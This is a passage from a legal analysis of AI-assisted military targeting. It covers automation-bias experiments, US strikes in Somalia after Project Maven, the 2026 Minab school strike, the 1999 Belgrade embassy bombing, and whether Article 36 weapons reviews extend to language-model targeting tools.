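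*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports much stronger effects in two simulated drone-strike experiments with 135 and 423 participants. Participants saw eight images for less than a second each, marked as containing enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and they had to remember whether it contained enemies or civilians. A robot gave a randomly chosen opinion, and participants could reconsider their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

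When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification 58.3% of the time in one experiment and 67.3% in the other. In the smaller experiment, their first answers were right in 72.1% of trials, but accuracy fell to 53.8% when the robot disagreed. The robot had warned them that it could make mistakes. Participants still reversed their identification 65.1% of the time when a version without a human appearance gave its verdicts only in a text box.

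Holbrook and colleagues emphasise that none of this resembled real target identification. The participants were university students and members of the public, and they had no photograph or file to check. Deferring to a second opinion is reasonable when one's own memory is poor, but they were wrong to assume that the robot was competent without any record of its performance.

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the aircraft task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where everyone could check the advice against the picture, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and civilians in 9.0%.

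These percentages include trials in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians, after adjusting for differences such as skill at the task. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when they were told the adviser had undergone extensive testing, but in only 4.6% when they were told testing was still under way. Civilians' rates differed little between the two conditions.

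Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, but this figure may be inflated. They count 516 trials for the cadets, which is about the total number of easier rounds with AI advice. The count may therefore include rounds in which the advice matched the cadet's first answer and there was nothing to change.

A smaller study looked at value judgments, which matter for proportionality. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 US military cadets work for three months with either a robot or a human adviser. The cadets then faced an imaginary war in which they had to choose how many soldiers and civilians to sacrifice, with total deaths of four to six million.

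The adviser recommended minimising total deaths, which meant sacrificing civilians. Twenty of the 41 cadets with a robot adviser moved towards that option, as did 10 of the 21 with a human adviser. When the adviser then argued for protecting civilians, 28 of these 30 changed their answer again. The shifts cannot be counted as errors, because the dilemma had no correct answer and no group reconsidered without advice. But they suggest that a commander's judgment may depend on which consideration an adviser raises last.

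The robot and the human were about equally persuasive, and Kahn and colleagues likewise found no significant difference in how their cadets responded to AI and human advice. A defender of targeting software could fairly say that commanders have always faced this problem with any single recommendation from their staff. However, a staff officer can't produce 1,000 recommendations in a day, and one who advised at random would probably soon be removed.

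The drone experiments and the West Point study produced very different results. Part of the difference arises because Holbrook and colleagues counted only cases where the adviser disagreed. The tasks and participants also differed. The most useful difference for law may be that the cadets could compare the advice with a picture in front of them, while the drone participants had only a fading memory. If that explains even part of the gap in results, giving reviewers the underlying evidence is a precaution against automation bias as well as model errors.

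Reviewers may become worse at catching a model's mistakes as the model becomes more accurate. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review of automation research, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied. A reviewer who has approved 200 correct nominations in a row may hardly look at the next one. The number of mistaken strikes could still fall, but by less than the model's improved accuracy would suggest.

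### Strikes in Somalia before and after Maven

Field evidence is scarcer. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, November 2026) compares US strikes in Somalia before and after December 2017, when Maven's image recognition, which did not involve a language model, arrived there. The Intercept published the analysis jointly with Airwars, whose records supplied the counts.

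Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) reports that Airwars recorded 64 alleged US strikes and at least 25 civilian deaths in the two years before Maven arrived, and 153 alleged strikes and at least 79 civilian deaths in the two years afterwards. Before Maven, about one strike in seven reportedly killed or injured civilians. Afterwards, more than one in five did.

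Most of the increase in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. If deaths per strike had stayed at the earlier level, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The larger number of strikes therefore accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and a higher death rate per strike accounts for the other 19. Shabibi points out that one would expect more strikes from a tool designed to find more targets faster.

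However, other things changed besides Maven. The Intercept (2019) reported that in March 2017 President Trump designated parts of Somalia as areas of active hostilities. This loosened rules that had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. Officers lower in the chain of command could now approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors. The earlier period also includes about nine months after the March decision, so it covers both the old rules and the new ones.

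According to Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism originally gathered much of the information on strikes before 2019. The people collecting the records therefore also changed during the period after Maven's arrival, and some of the difference could come from how researchers found and recorded deaths.

The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, so nobody outside it can compare strikes made with and without Maven. The Somali figures do not show that using Maven led to more civilian deaths, but they also do not support the claim that it made strikes more precise. Shabibi found no evidence for that claim elsewhere.

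Some old accuracy figures for Maven still circulate. Manson's book on the project reports that its first image-recognition models had a detection accuracy below 30%, and at times below 10%, in new terrain with uncertain conditions. These figures do not concern language models, and they may not apply to Somalia, because developers first trained the software on thousands of hours of Somali drone footage. In *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), the project's integration lead calls Somalia "more of a free-for-all" than higher-profile American wars.

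Even a correct detection can contribute to a wrongful death. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A survivor named Barakat said that he and two friends were farm workers driving home. The friends died and he lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim. If his account is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle, and the mistake was treating it as a threat.

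### Whether the law requires safeguards against a known bias

A force might know about this research but still give its reviewers a screen that shows only the model's recommendation and an approve button. A check that people tend to perform badly is a poor form of verification, even though neither Article 57 nor the customary duty that binds the United States and Israel mentions bias. In Boothby's view, a force must use practices known to reduce misidentification, so this force would be in breach if a better design was practicable.

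A state would find it hard to claim that it did not know about automation bias. By October 2024, nearly 60 countries had endorsed a US-led political declaration on military AI that calls for training to reduce it. The declaration is not legally binding, but it is evidence of what governments knew.

Showing which safeguards work is harder. The cadets' results suggest that training may help, but people who choose a military academy differ from other students in many ways, and Kahn and colleagues don't claim to have isolated the cause. A warning that the system can make mistakes was not enough in the drone experiments.

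Another proposal is to make reviewers think before they see the machine's answer, or to show the answer only on request. Holbrook and colleagues cite an experiment in which such measures reduced overreliance when people planned healthy meals, but they did not test these measures on decisions to kill. In their study, participants recorded an answer before the robot spoke, and most changed it when the robot disagreed. Forming a hurried first impression is evidently not enough to prevent overreliance, though examining the evidence properly first might be.

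According to research that Kahn and colleagues cite, simplistic or mentally demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, while the best designs make people engage critically and verify the output independently. Showing reviewers a model's own justification could therefore make their reviews worse. Tossell and colleagues recommend showing competing considerations together, which seems sensible for proportionality, but they did not test it.

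On this evidence, a court could not easily hold that the law requires a particular screen layout or training course. The argument for a breach is much stronger if reviewers can't open the underlying evidence, because access to it is already part of ordinary verification. It is also strong if a force has never measured how its reviewers perform. Staff can plant entries they know to be wrong among the real nominations, count how many the reviewers reject, and remove the rest before anyone approves a strike list. With 40 planted entries, they could easily tell a team that catches 90% from one that catches half. A commander who learned that reviewers were missing half the mistakes, but kept the same pace for targets that could wait, would struggle to argue that nothing more was feasible.

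## The Minab school strike as a test of the precaution rules

On the morning of 28 February 2026, in the first hours of the US and Israeli war on Iran, American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh girls' elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. Well over 100 children died. US targeting data still listed the building as part of a naval base, about a decade after it had become a school. The Pentagon has not published its findings, so the public account rests mainly on unnamed officials, satellite images and a few statements to Congress. The United States is not a party to Additional Protocol I, but customary law still required it to take feasible precautions to protect the people in the school.

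### How the school stayed on the target list

The school building once stood inside a compound of the Revolutionary Guards' navy. According to Just Security's legal analysis *When Intelligence Fails*, between 2013 and 2016 the Iranians fenced it off from the base, took down watchtowers, opened three public entrances, painted a sports field on the asphalt and decorated the walls in blue and pink. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which supplies target data to US commands, continued to code it as military.

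In 2019 an analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital tool that had no link to the official target database. *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, published by The Decoder, reports that the Los Angeles Times uncovered this. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual data entry, and its replacement is years behind schedule. Staff reviewed the site several times without correcting its record. Senator Tim Kaine (2026) complained in a 24 July letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target".

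Old imagery may not fully explain the mistake. The Decoder cites a New York Times report that the military's imagery was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. But *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation that found painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings in a commercial satellite image from 2018. If both reports are right, the military's own imagery may have shown, on close inspection, that the site was a school.

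The base was a deliberate target, chosen long in advance. Albergotti (2026) reports in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that reviewers usually look at such targets again 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If something seems odd, they can ask for software to compare old and new satellite images pixel by pixel. His sources did not know whether anyone had requested this comparison. Central Command could also have ordered target vetting, an optional check on the accuracy of the underlying intelligence. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable, but it is unclear whether Central Command ordered it.

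The most damaging claim, from CNN's sources in Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, is that senior commanders bypassed database warnings that intelligence on potential Iranian targets was severely out of date. Two sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets for the start of the war. Officers at Central Command then reportedly created the coordinates from the DIA's data without comparing it with current imagery. Erfan writes that no civilian-harm official reviewed the site, and that Central Command's team for that work had shrunk from ten people to one.

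The missiles struck between about 10:00 and 10:45, during lessons. Just Security counts three hits on the compound, while Bloomberg, according to Erfan's summary, counts two. After the first hit, the principal reportedly moved pupils into a prayer room and phoned their parents to collect them, but the second missile hit that room.

### The death toll

Published death tolls range from just over 150 to about 180. Cohen reports that Iranian state media gave a toll of 168 children and 14 adults. Minab's prosecutor, Ebrahim Taheri, counted 156 dead, 120 of them schoolchildren. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) cites both Taheri's count and one by independent investigators, who counted 157 dead, including 123 children.

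Early Western reports of the death toll also varied. Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) put it at 165 or more, while the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026), an interview with the legal researcher Marta Bo, put it at 175 or more. *What we know about alleged strike on Iran school* (2026), from the French news agency AFP, explains that AFP reporters could not reach the site to check. Airwars later documented the names and ages of the dead from open sources. The exact toll does not affect whether the attackers took feasible precautions.

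### An unpublished investigation

Within a week, according to Cohen, the first two stages of the military's damage assessment indicated that the United States was responsible. In the third stage, which normally follows, analysts, usually from the DIA, examine all the relevant imagery and intelligence. Nobody had ordered that stage by early July. An official told CNN that a separate investigation, led by a general from outside Central Command, was meant to replace it.

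That general submitted findings in April. On 19 May Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said the inquiry was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government, 2026, *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*). President Trump, who had at first blamed Iran, said in July that he doubted there could be a conclusive report. Lawmakers demanded the findings that month (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The Pentagon had still not released them on 26 November, when *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reviewed the campaign.

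The secrecy may have weakened precautions. CNN's sources said that Central Command let only a handful of officers see what the investigators had learned from interviews, although commanders still striking Iran could have used it to avoid similar mistakes. Withholding a known cause of error from the people choosing the next targets is hard to reconcile with the duty of constant care, unless Central Command passed on the lesson in some other way.

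### Conflicting accounts of AI's part

In March, sources mostly blamed people. The Washington Post (2026) reported that the cause was probably an intelligence error on the target list. Officials told The New York Times that AI was unlikely to have caused the mistake, according to Gizmodo's *Outdated Targeting Data Blamed for Strike on Iranian School*. Albergotti argued that software would probably have avoided the mistake, since the school appeared in an internet search and in Iranian business listings.

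Bloomberg's September investigation, which cited officials involved in the unreleased Pentagon review, gave AI a larger role. Erfan's newsletter is openly hostile to the Trump administration, but its summary of Bloomberg's findings is specific. The investigators listed flawed intelligence, old imagery, staff cuts and overreliance on AI. Maven had cut the time needed to build and vet target lists from hours to minutes. Some Central Command staff expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence about Minab, but it did not.

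Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". It also said there was no evidence that its software was at fault.

These accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest. The false entry was older than Maven's language models, and people had failed to correct it. If staff skipped a check because they assumed Maven would raise an alarm, they made an error of omission, a form of automation bias. Both "human error" and "overreliance on AI" would fit that mistake. Palantir's defence does not settle the matter, because software can work as designed while its users expect it to do something it was never built to do.

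No public evidence shows that a language model chose the school. The Decoder writes that Claude, inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, but does not show that the school was among them or that Claude produced any text about it. The heise online article *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* concludes that a chatbot apparently played no decisive role in selecting targets. The unpublished findings could change this assessment, particularly if they include records of what users asked Maven and what it displayed.

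### Who planned the strike, and what they could have known

Under any reading of the phrase, the Central Command officers who turned the DIA's entry into coordinates were planning an attack, and the commanders who approved the target were deciding on it. It is less clear whether the phrase covers the DIA analysts who maintained the entry in peacetime. Even if it doesn't, whoever gave the final approval needed information that was good enough on 28 February.

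The 2019 analyst knew about the changes, but the officers who set the coordinates apparently did not. A court judging one officer would ask what that officer could reasonably have found out. The standard for the state has to be stricter, because otherwise a government could improve its legal position by keeping its databases separate. The committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 campaign for the Yugoslavia tribunal's prosecutor expected an effective system for target information, and a system that loses a correct observation for seven years is not very effective.

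The reported warnings matter more than the lost note because they reached people with the power to act. A commander warned that many entries were out of date would have had no grounds for trusting this one without a fresh check, even though the warning would not have identified the building as a school.

| Check | What it would probably have shown | Obstacle on or before 28 February |
|---|---|---|
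| Heed the database warnings | That the entry was no longer reliable | The rush to provide targets |
| Search the web and business listings | A school at the site | A few minutes of an analyst's time per target |
| Compare a recent satellite image with an old one | A dividing wall, separate entrances and a playground | Analysts' time, multiplied across the target list |
| Ask civilian-harm staff to review the site | Probably the same public evidence | Central Command had one such person left |
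| Link the analyst's tool to the target database | The 2019 note | Software work that had to begin long before the war |

The first three checks were practically possible for a fixed building whose conversion was visible in commercial imagery. A defender of the commanders could object that this judgment relies on hindsight. The commanders did not know which of 1,000 entries was wrong, so the work required has to include checking all the targets that would have been confirmed.

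Even on that basis, the amount of work seems modest. If an analyst needed ten minutes to search the web for each site, checking 1,000 targets would take about 167 hours, or a little over eight hours for a team of 20. Most of this work needed no special access, because a school's name, neighbours and opening hours are not secret. The team could also have started with sites in towns and left remote radar stations for later.

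The need for surprise gave the commanders some reason to hurry on the opening day. But the United States chose when to attack, the building could not move, and the entry had been wrong for years. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

Just Security finds the use of such old data "difficult to reconcile" with the duty to do everything feasible, and treats the failure to verify as a violation separate from the attack on a civilian building. Bo also sees serious violations of the duty to take precautions. On the reported facts they are right, because the public evidence was so easy to find, even without CNN's account of the warnings. Their conclusion would be weaker if the unpublished records showed that a reviewer had examined a recent image and honestly misread it.

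The US position on distinction is more lenient, since it accepts a reasonable, good-faith belief that a target is military. In this case that defence depends on verification, because a belief is hard to call reasonable if it rests on an entry that the holder had been warned not to trust. The estimate of civilian harm depended on the same entry. Planners who mistook the school for a naval building might have predicted few or no civilian deaths, and a proportionality calculation based on that prediction could not have protected the children.

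The later missiles raise a question about the duty to cancel or suspend an attack. If the crew launched them all before the first one landed, there may have been no chance to reassess. If someone could have seen the first hit in time to stop the others, failing to look was a further breach. Just Security notes that investigators must establish which of these happened.

Lawyers disagree more sharply about whether the strike was a war crime. According to Shalev, a UN fact-finding mission reported in September that it had reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. A mistake based on stale data falls well short of the intent a war crime requires, according to Just Security, but Bo argues that a gross failure to verify can be evidence of intent or recklessness.

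### If a language model had handled the file

Suppose a language model had ranked the compound among the most important targets in Iran, and everything else had happened as reported. If the model had worked from the DIA's entry, its ranking would have added no evidence that the building was military. But the ranking might have given the old entry a "false aura of analytical confidence", a phrase Just Security uses about targeting software in general.

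The ranking could still have done harm by moving the site into the first wave, when reviewers had the least time. The officers who set the ranking criteria could have told the model to hold back any populated site with old data until someone had checked it. The officer who approved the strike would still have had to make the same check as before, because a site's importance doesn't show whether it is still a valid target.

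Suppose instead that the model had summarised the file and left out the date of the last observation. A commander who saw only the summary would have a better personal defence than one who knowingly bypassed a warning. The defence would be incomplete, because a commander should question a target file with no date.

Much of the blame would shift to the officials who put the summarising tool into service. If they had never tested how often it dropped dates, or had tested it and accepted the omissions, they would have failed to take an easy precaution. The state would remain in breach in either case, because its staff could still have found the school online.

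In a different version, the model detects the playground in a recent image and adds "possible school; check before strike" to the file, but nobody reads it. This resembles what happened to the analyst's note, except that the warning is in the system that planners use every day, so the commander could hardly claim that the information was unavailable.

The strength of the case would depend on how many such warnings there were. If the model flagged 30 of 1,000 targets and each warning took 20 minutes to check, checking them all would take ten hours. If it flagged 900, checking them would take 300 hours, and reviewers would soon learn to ignore the warnings. A force that configured its software to produce so many warnings could not ignore them and still cite them as proof of its care. It would have to adjust the software, add reviewers or approve fewer targets.

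### The embassy in Belgrade

The United States had made a fatal database error long before Maven existed. On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese citizens. The intended target was the nearby headquarters of a Yugoslav arms procurement agency. CIA staff had estimated the headquarters' position from its street address, using a method unsuited to aiming bombs. The databases that should have exposed the mistake still listed the embassy at an address it had left in 1996.

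That July, CIA director George Tenet told Congress that an intelligence officer had doubted it was the right building and had raised the matter with colleagues. The attack went ahead anyway. The Minab case is uncomfortably similar, and there too an employee had noticed something wrong.

The prosecutor's committee examined the bombing and recommended no further investigation. It thought the aircrew bore no responsibility for being given the wrong target. It also thought that holding senior leaders criminally responsible would be inappropriate, because officials of another agency had given them wrong information.

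The Minab commanders could invoke this reasoning because their data came from the DIA, but the military's own databases reportedly carried warnings that they bypassed. In Belgrade, none of the databases used to check the target contained the embassy's correct location. If CNN's sources are right, the Minab commanders cannot claim that they innocently relied on another agency's mistake. The missile crew, who presumably knew nothing of the warnings, could invoke the reasoning much more safely.

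The committee also made no finding that the United States had complied with its duty to take precautions. It was advising a prosecutor on whether to investigate individuals for crimes, and a state can breach the duty to verify even if no individual has committed a crime. The United States apologised for the bombing and later paid compensation to the victims' families and to China.

### Changes to Maven and to target review

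Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to the software, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*, which relays another Bloomberg report. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts decide whether a building is in military or civilian use. Staff also consult more public sources and follow stricter procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

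A later improvement does not prove an earlier breach. American courts generally do not accept a later repair as evidence of negligence, partly because doing so would discourage repairs. They may admit it to show that a precaution was feasible if the defendant denies that it was. This rule does not govern the law of armed conflict, but its distinction between proving a breach and showing feasibility is useful for Minab.

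The procedural changes are strong evidence of what had been feasible. Looking at public sources and rechecking old targets required no new technology, and commercial images had shown the school for years. The new software features are weaker evidence, because an officer on 27 February could not have used a function that Palantir had not yet built. But the Pentagon could have asked for one much earlier, and Palantir and the military had the changes working within seven months of the strike. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for such features in AI tools and so do not get them.

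The changes only partly fix the original fault. Maven still cannot correct the military's authoritative databases, and it is unclear from published accounts whether analysts' notes now reach them. Some staff had expected Maven to catch stale data even though no one had told them it could, and they may trust it even more now that this is an advertised function. Central Command could test how well Maven does this by planting outdated entries among real nominations, as with any other reviewer. Until Central Command knows how many Maven misses, an analyst still has to open the file and look at a recent picture of the building.

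## Whether a tool that only advises needs a weapons review

Before the war, Central Command could have planted outdated entries among Maven's targets to test whether the software flagged them. The duty to take precautions doesn't clearly require such a test in peacetime, but Article 36 of Additional Protocol I might, because it is one of the few rules of international humanitarian law that apply in peace as well as war (Buchan 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*).

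The article requires a state party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a "new weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether the Protocol, or any other international law binding on the state, would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". Each state conducts its own reviews. Some of the states drafting the Protocol wanted an international body to judge new weapons, but the idea found little support, according to Netta Goussac and Rain Liivoja in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025).

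### The terms of Article 36

The Protocol doesn't define the terms in Article 36. In a post for the ICRC's law and policy blog, Klonowska writes that the drafters deliberately left them undefined, partly so that states could not avoid a review by inventing a different kind of tool.

"New" means new to the state. In its 2006 guide to these reviews, the ICRC includes weapons that a state buys off the shelf or acquires for the first time, even if the technology is old. A chatbot that banks have used for years could therefore be new to an army that buys it for targeting. Under the guide, a state should also review a weapon again if it modifies the weapon or joins a treaty that may affect the weapon's legality.

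A "weapon" is an instrument that can carry out attacks. States generally extend the term to weapon systems, including parts that are integral to the weapon. The Netherlands and Switzerland, for example, would review a targeting sensor together with its missile system. Buchan counts all of Iron Dome, Israel's air-defence system, as a weapon system because an unbroken chain runs from identifying an incoming rocket to intercepting it.

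Lawyers once treated "means" as another word for weapons. Many now follow Justin McClelland, an officer who reviewed weapons for the British armed forces. In 2003 he defined means as equipment that is not itself a weapon but has "a direct impact on the offensive capability of the force". Mine-clearing vehicles are an example. Many states also review some cyber tools, so a tool doesn't fall outside the article just because it is software.

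A "method" is a way of using a weapon or means. Buchan limits the term to structural choices, such as bombing from high altitude, and excludes the particular tactics and procedures that troops follow. The ICRC's guide also includes tactics, rules of engagement and operating procedures for using weapons. A standing order that gives reviewers two minutes to approve each target a model recommends could therefore be a method under the ICRC's wording, but probably not under Buchan's.

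The duty begins early because it covers "study, development, acquisition or adoption". A review at the study stage can be light, and a more intensive one usually follows during development. If a police surveillance program turns out to be useful in war, Buchan would require a review as soon as the state identifies that use. A state considering buying a tool is already studying it, and can't rely on the seller's opinion or another state's review. Companies do most of the development of language models, often with no military purpose in mind, so the buyer's review may be the first time anyone examines the model against the law of targeting.

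### The dispute over custom

For states outside the Protocol, any duty to carry out reviews depends mainly on customary law, which is hard to prove here. Buchan describes the Baxter paradox, in which nearly every state has joined a treaty, so few remain outside it to show that they follow the same rule as custom. International courts have sometimes treated very wide membership as evidence of custom, particularly when successive treaties repeat a rule. The St Petersburg Declaration of 1868 already contained a duty to review new weapons.

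Fewer than 20 countries are known to carry out reviews, although 175 states are parties to the Protocol. Buchan finds that the United States and Israel are the only states outside the Protocol known to do so. Israel told a UN meeting in 2016 that reviews were the best way to ensure that a state uses only lawful means of warfare, but it did not call them a customary duty. The Lieber Institute's *Field-Modified Weapons under the Law of War* quotes a statement that the Pentagon "does not consider customary law to require these reviews as such".

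The ICRC's guide offers an argument that doesn't depend on state practice. States may not use illegal weapons, so a state that takes this ban seriously has to find out whether its new weapons are legal. That is a good reason to carry out a review, but it doesn't make skipping one a separate breach, because a state that fields a lawful rifle without reviewing it has not used an illegal weapon.

A stronger argument starts from Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions, which bind the United States and Israel. Article 1 obliges states to "respect and to ensure respect" for the Conventions, and Buchan concludes that this requires a legal review before a state fields a new weapon, means or method. This duty would be narrower than the one in Article 36, because it would not begin at the study stage and the review would cover only IHL. In the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2025),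 Tobias Vestner and Nicolò Borgesano also see some evidence that any customary duty is narrower than the treaty's.

A state outside the Protocol could therefore accept a duty to review its bombs but deny that it covers software that advises where to drop them. Parties such as the United Kingdom and Germany can't dispute the duty, so for them the question is whether such software counts as a means or method of warfare.

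### Software that causes no harm by itself

On the narrowest reading, a state must review only things that cause harm and their integral parts. A 1979 US Army regulation quoted by Buchan limits weapon systems to components with "a direct injuring or damaging effect". Sari and Evans come close to this reading when they argue that software which only informs a commander is neither a means nor a method of attack. A sensible reason for drawing the line here is that weapons law is largely about effects, such as whether a bomb's blast can be confined to a military objective, and a ranked list of targets has no effect until someone acts on it.

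But this reading can make the need for a review depend on how engineers connect the software. A program that sends coordinates straight to a missile would need review as part of the weapon system, while one that shows the same coordinates to an officer who types them in would not, even though a wrong coordinate would kill the same people. Supporters can answer that the officer is a safeguard. That is true if the officer has the time and information to check the coordinates, but somebody has to establish this before the state relies on the officer's check.

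Klonowska would look at a tool's function instead. She points out that states already review cyber tools that cause damage only through a chain of effects, and proposes four criteria for deciding whether a non-weaponised tool needs a review:

1. **Compliance with international law.** Does the law expressly prohibit the item or its expected use? If not, could its intended use in an operational environment violate the law?
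2. **Integral to military decisions and operations.** Will the item be an integral part of critical decisions, such as targeting decisions, and contribute to a chain of effects that inflicts harm, injury or damage?
3. **Actionable information.** Does the item interpret, translate or filter information before people receive it, in a way that may significantly affect their decisions? A camera that shows a video feed does not. Software that recognises targets in the feed does.
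4. **Intended use in hostilities.** Is the item meant for the conduct of hostilities, in support of critical military decisions?

Klonowska illustrates the second criterion with a facial recognition program that tends to misidentify certain women. A force might run such a program alongside its operations to improve the program's accuracy. If the program became an integral part of targeting, its recommendations could lead to unlawful attacks, even if a person made each final decision.

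One objection is that these criteria would also cover maps and spreadsheets. A map leaves out most of what is on the ground, and a planner who uses one to choose an approach route is making a critical decision. A spreadsheet that estimates casualties interprets data. If all of these needed a legal review, the few officials who conduct reviews would have less time to review dangerous weapons.

The third criterion answers part of the objection by excluding an ordinary map, which mainly displays information. It doesn't exclude the spreadsheet, perhaps rightly, because a formula that underestimates how many people live in a block of flats can distort hundreds of proportionality judgments. A lawyer and an engineer could probably check that formula in an afternoon. A state can keep the burden manageable by matching the depth of each review to the tool's influence on attacks.

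The first criterion, whether the use of a tool could violate the law, is roughly what the review is supposed to determine, so an official who applied it thoroughly would already have done the review. It works better as a quick screening question about whether a mistake by the tool could plausibly contribute to an unlawful attack.

### Reviewing the practice instead of the program

States could also review model-assisted targeting as a method of warfare. The ICRC's April 2025 *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* classes AI built into weapons as a "means" and AI that influences how forces use weapons as a "method". The ICRC says states should also review AI used in military decisions if it affects the use of weapons, enables cyber operations or supports detention.

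This approach focuses on the most likely source of harm. According to Assaad and Dorsey, Israel's Lavender and Gospel could in principle meet the formal criteria of an Article 36 review, and the problem is more how the military uses them. A program that suggests ten targets a week to a careful team may be harmless, but the same program could be dangerous if it suggests 1,000 a day to people who have seconds for each, and a review of the program alone might not detect the difference.

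Critics can reply that this stretches the word "method" to cover staff work. Shift patterns, pilot training and the layout of an operations room also influence how a force uses its weapons, but nobody reviews those under Article 36.

The objection is weaker if "method" covers only a settled practice that helps determine what a force attacks. Striking from machine-generated lists after a brief human check is such a practice. A remaining practical problem is that a force can adopt a practice without any official decision. A commander may shorten the checks during a busy week and never restore them, and the officials who approved the software may not find out.

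### Where Buchan and SIPRI come down

Buchan concludes that Lavender, Gospel and Where's Daddy?, a third Israeli system that tracks people to their homes, are all means of warfare. All three help operators find enemy forces or structures and so directly affect Israel's offensive capability, even though people make the final decisions. Buchan does not count systems that map terrain or help aircraft and ships navigate as means of warfare.

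The weak point in this argument is the word "direct", since a person comes between the software's suggestion and the strike. But McClelland's definition concerns the force's capability to attack, and a force that can find ten times as many targets is more capable of attacking, even if people check each one. Always excluding maps is harder to justify. Buchan relies on a test that covers surveillance systems if they collect and process "information used in the targeting process", and a terrain model that helps planners choose where to aim would meet that test.

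Blanchard and Bruun are more cautious in SIPRI's 2025 study. They have no doubt that autonomous weapons require review, but find it "less clear" how far the duty covers decision support, especially sub-components such as critical software, because decision support informs legal assessments rather than carrying them out. They report the ICRC's broader position without adopting it, and note that states and experts have yet to address the issue systematically.

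Blanchard and Bruun describe the state of agreement accurately, but Buchan's reading of the treaty is better for software that nominates targets, because the drafters chose broad terms and, under the now common definition, a means of warfare need not cause harm itself. The case for requiring a review is weaker for software that only retrieves documents, and weaker still for any state bound only by customary law.

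### Four tools

The table applies Klonowska's criteria to four language-model tools. The results depend on how a force intends to use each tool, so the same product could appear in more than one row.

| Tool | Could its use lead to a breach? | Integral to targeting decisions? | Provides actionable information? | Intended for hostilities? | Review needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document search assistant | Yes, if it omits a warning | Only if planners build target files with it | Yes, if it selects and summarises; barely, if it only returns whole documents | Depends on the unit | Yes for target files; no for general office work |
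| Target-ranking model | Yes, if it promotes a protected site | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Drafter of strike options | Yes, if it proposes an unlawful attack or needless harm | Yes, if planners start from its drafts | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Model linked to weapon assignment | Yes, and an error can reach a weapon quickly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The search assistant is the hardest to classify, because a user can turn it into a recommending tool by asking a different question. A state could approve it for retrieval only and have the software block or record requests to rank targets. Otherwise, its use may gradually expand beyond retrieval. Assaad and Dorsey recall that Maven began as a tool for analysing video and that experiments by its operators led to its use for targeting.

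The narrow view would exempt both the ranking model and the drafter, as long as a person decides what to do with the output. Under the method view, officials would review how planners use these tools, including how much of the evidence the planners see. Unlike the ranking model, the drafter may propose a large bomb for a target that a small one would destroy, so testers have to examine its expected harm as well as the choice of target.

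The views largely converge on the fourth tool. Blanchard and Bruun mention experimental programmes that connect decision support to fire-control systems, so that the AI automatically cues a weapon for the human user. Software that passes a target to a particular launcher is arguably integral to the weapon system, even if someone still has to press a button, and calling it an adviser would make little legal difference.

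### Model, platform, configuration or concept of use

If a review is required, officials have to decide what to review. The base model is the model as the supplier trained it, before anyone connects it to military data. It can write code, translate letters or rank targets, so it has no single "normal or expected use", which is what reviewers have to assess. Approving a general-purpose model for war would mean approving it without knowing how it would be used.

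The platform connects the model to databases, maps and other software. Its configuration includes the score threshold, the standing instructions to the model, the records it can search and what users see on screen. The concept of use sets out who will use the tool, against which kinds of target, where, at what pace and with what checks.

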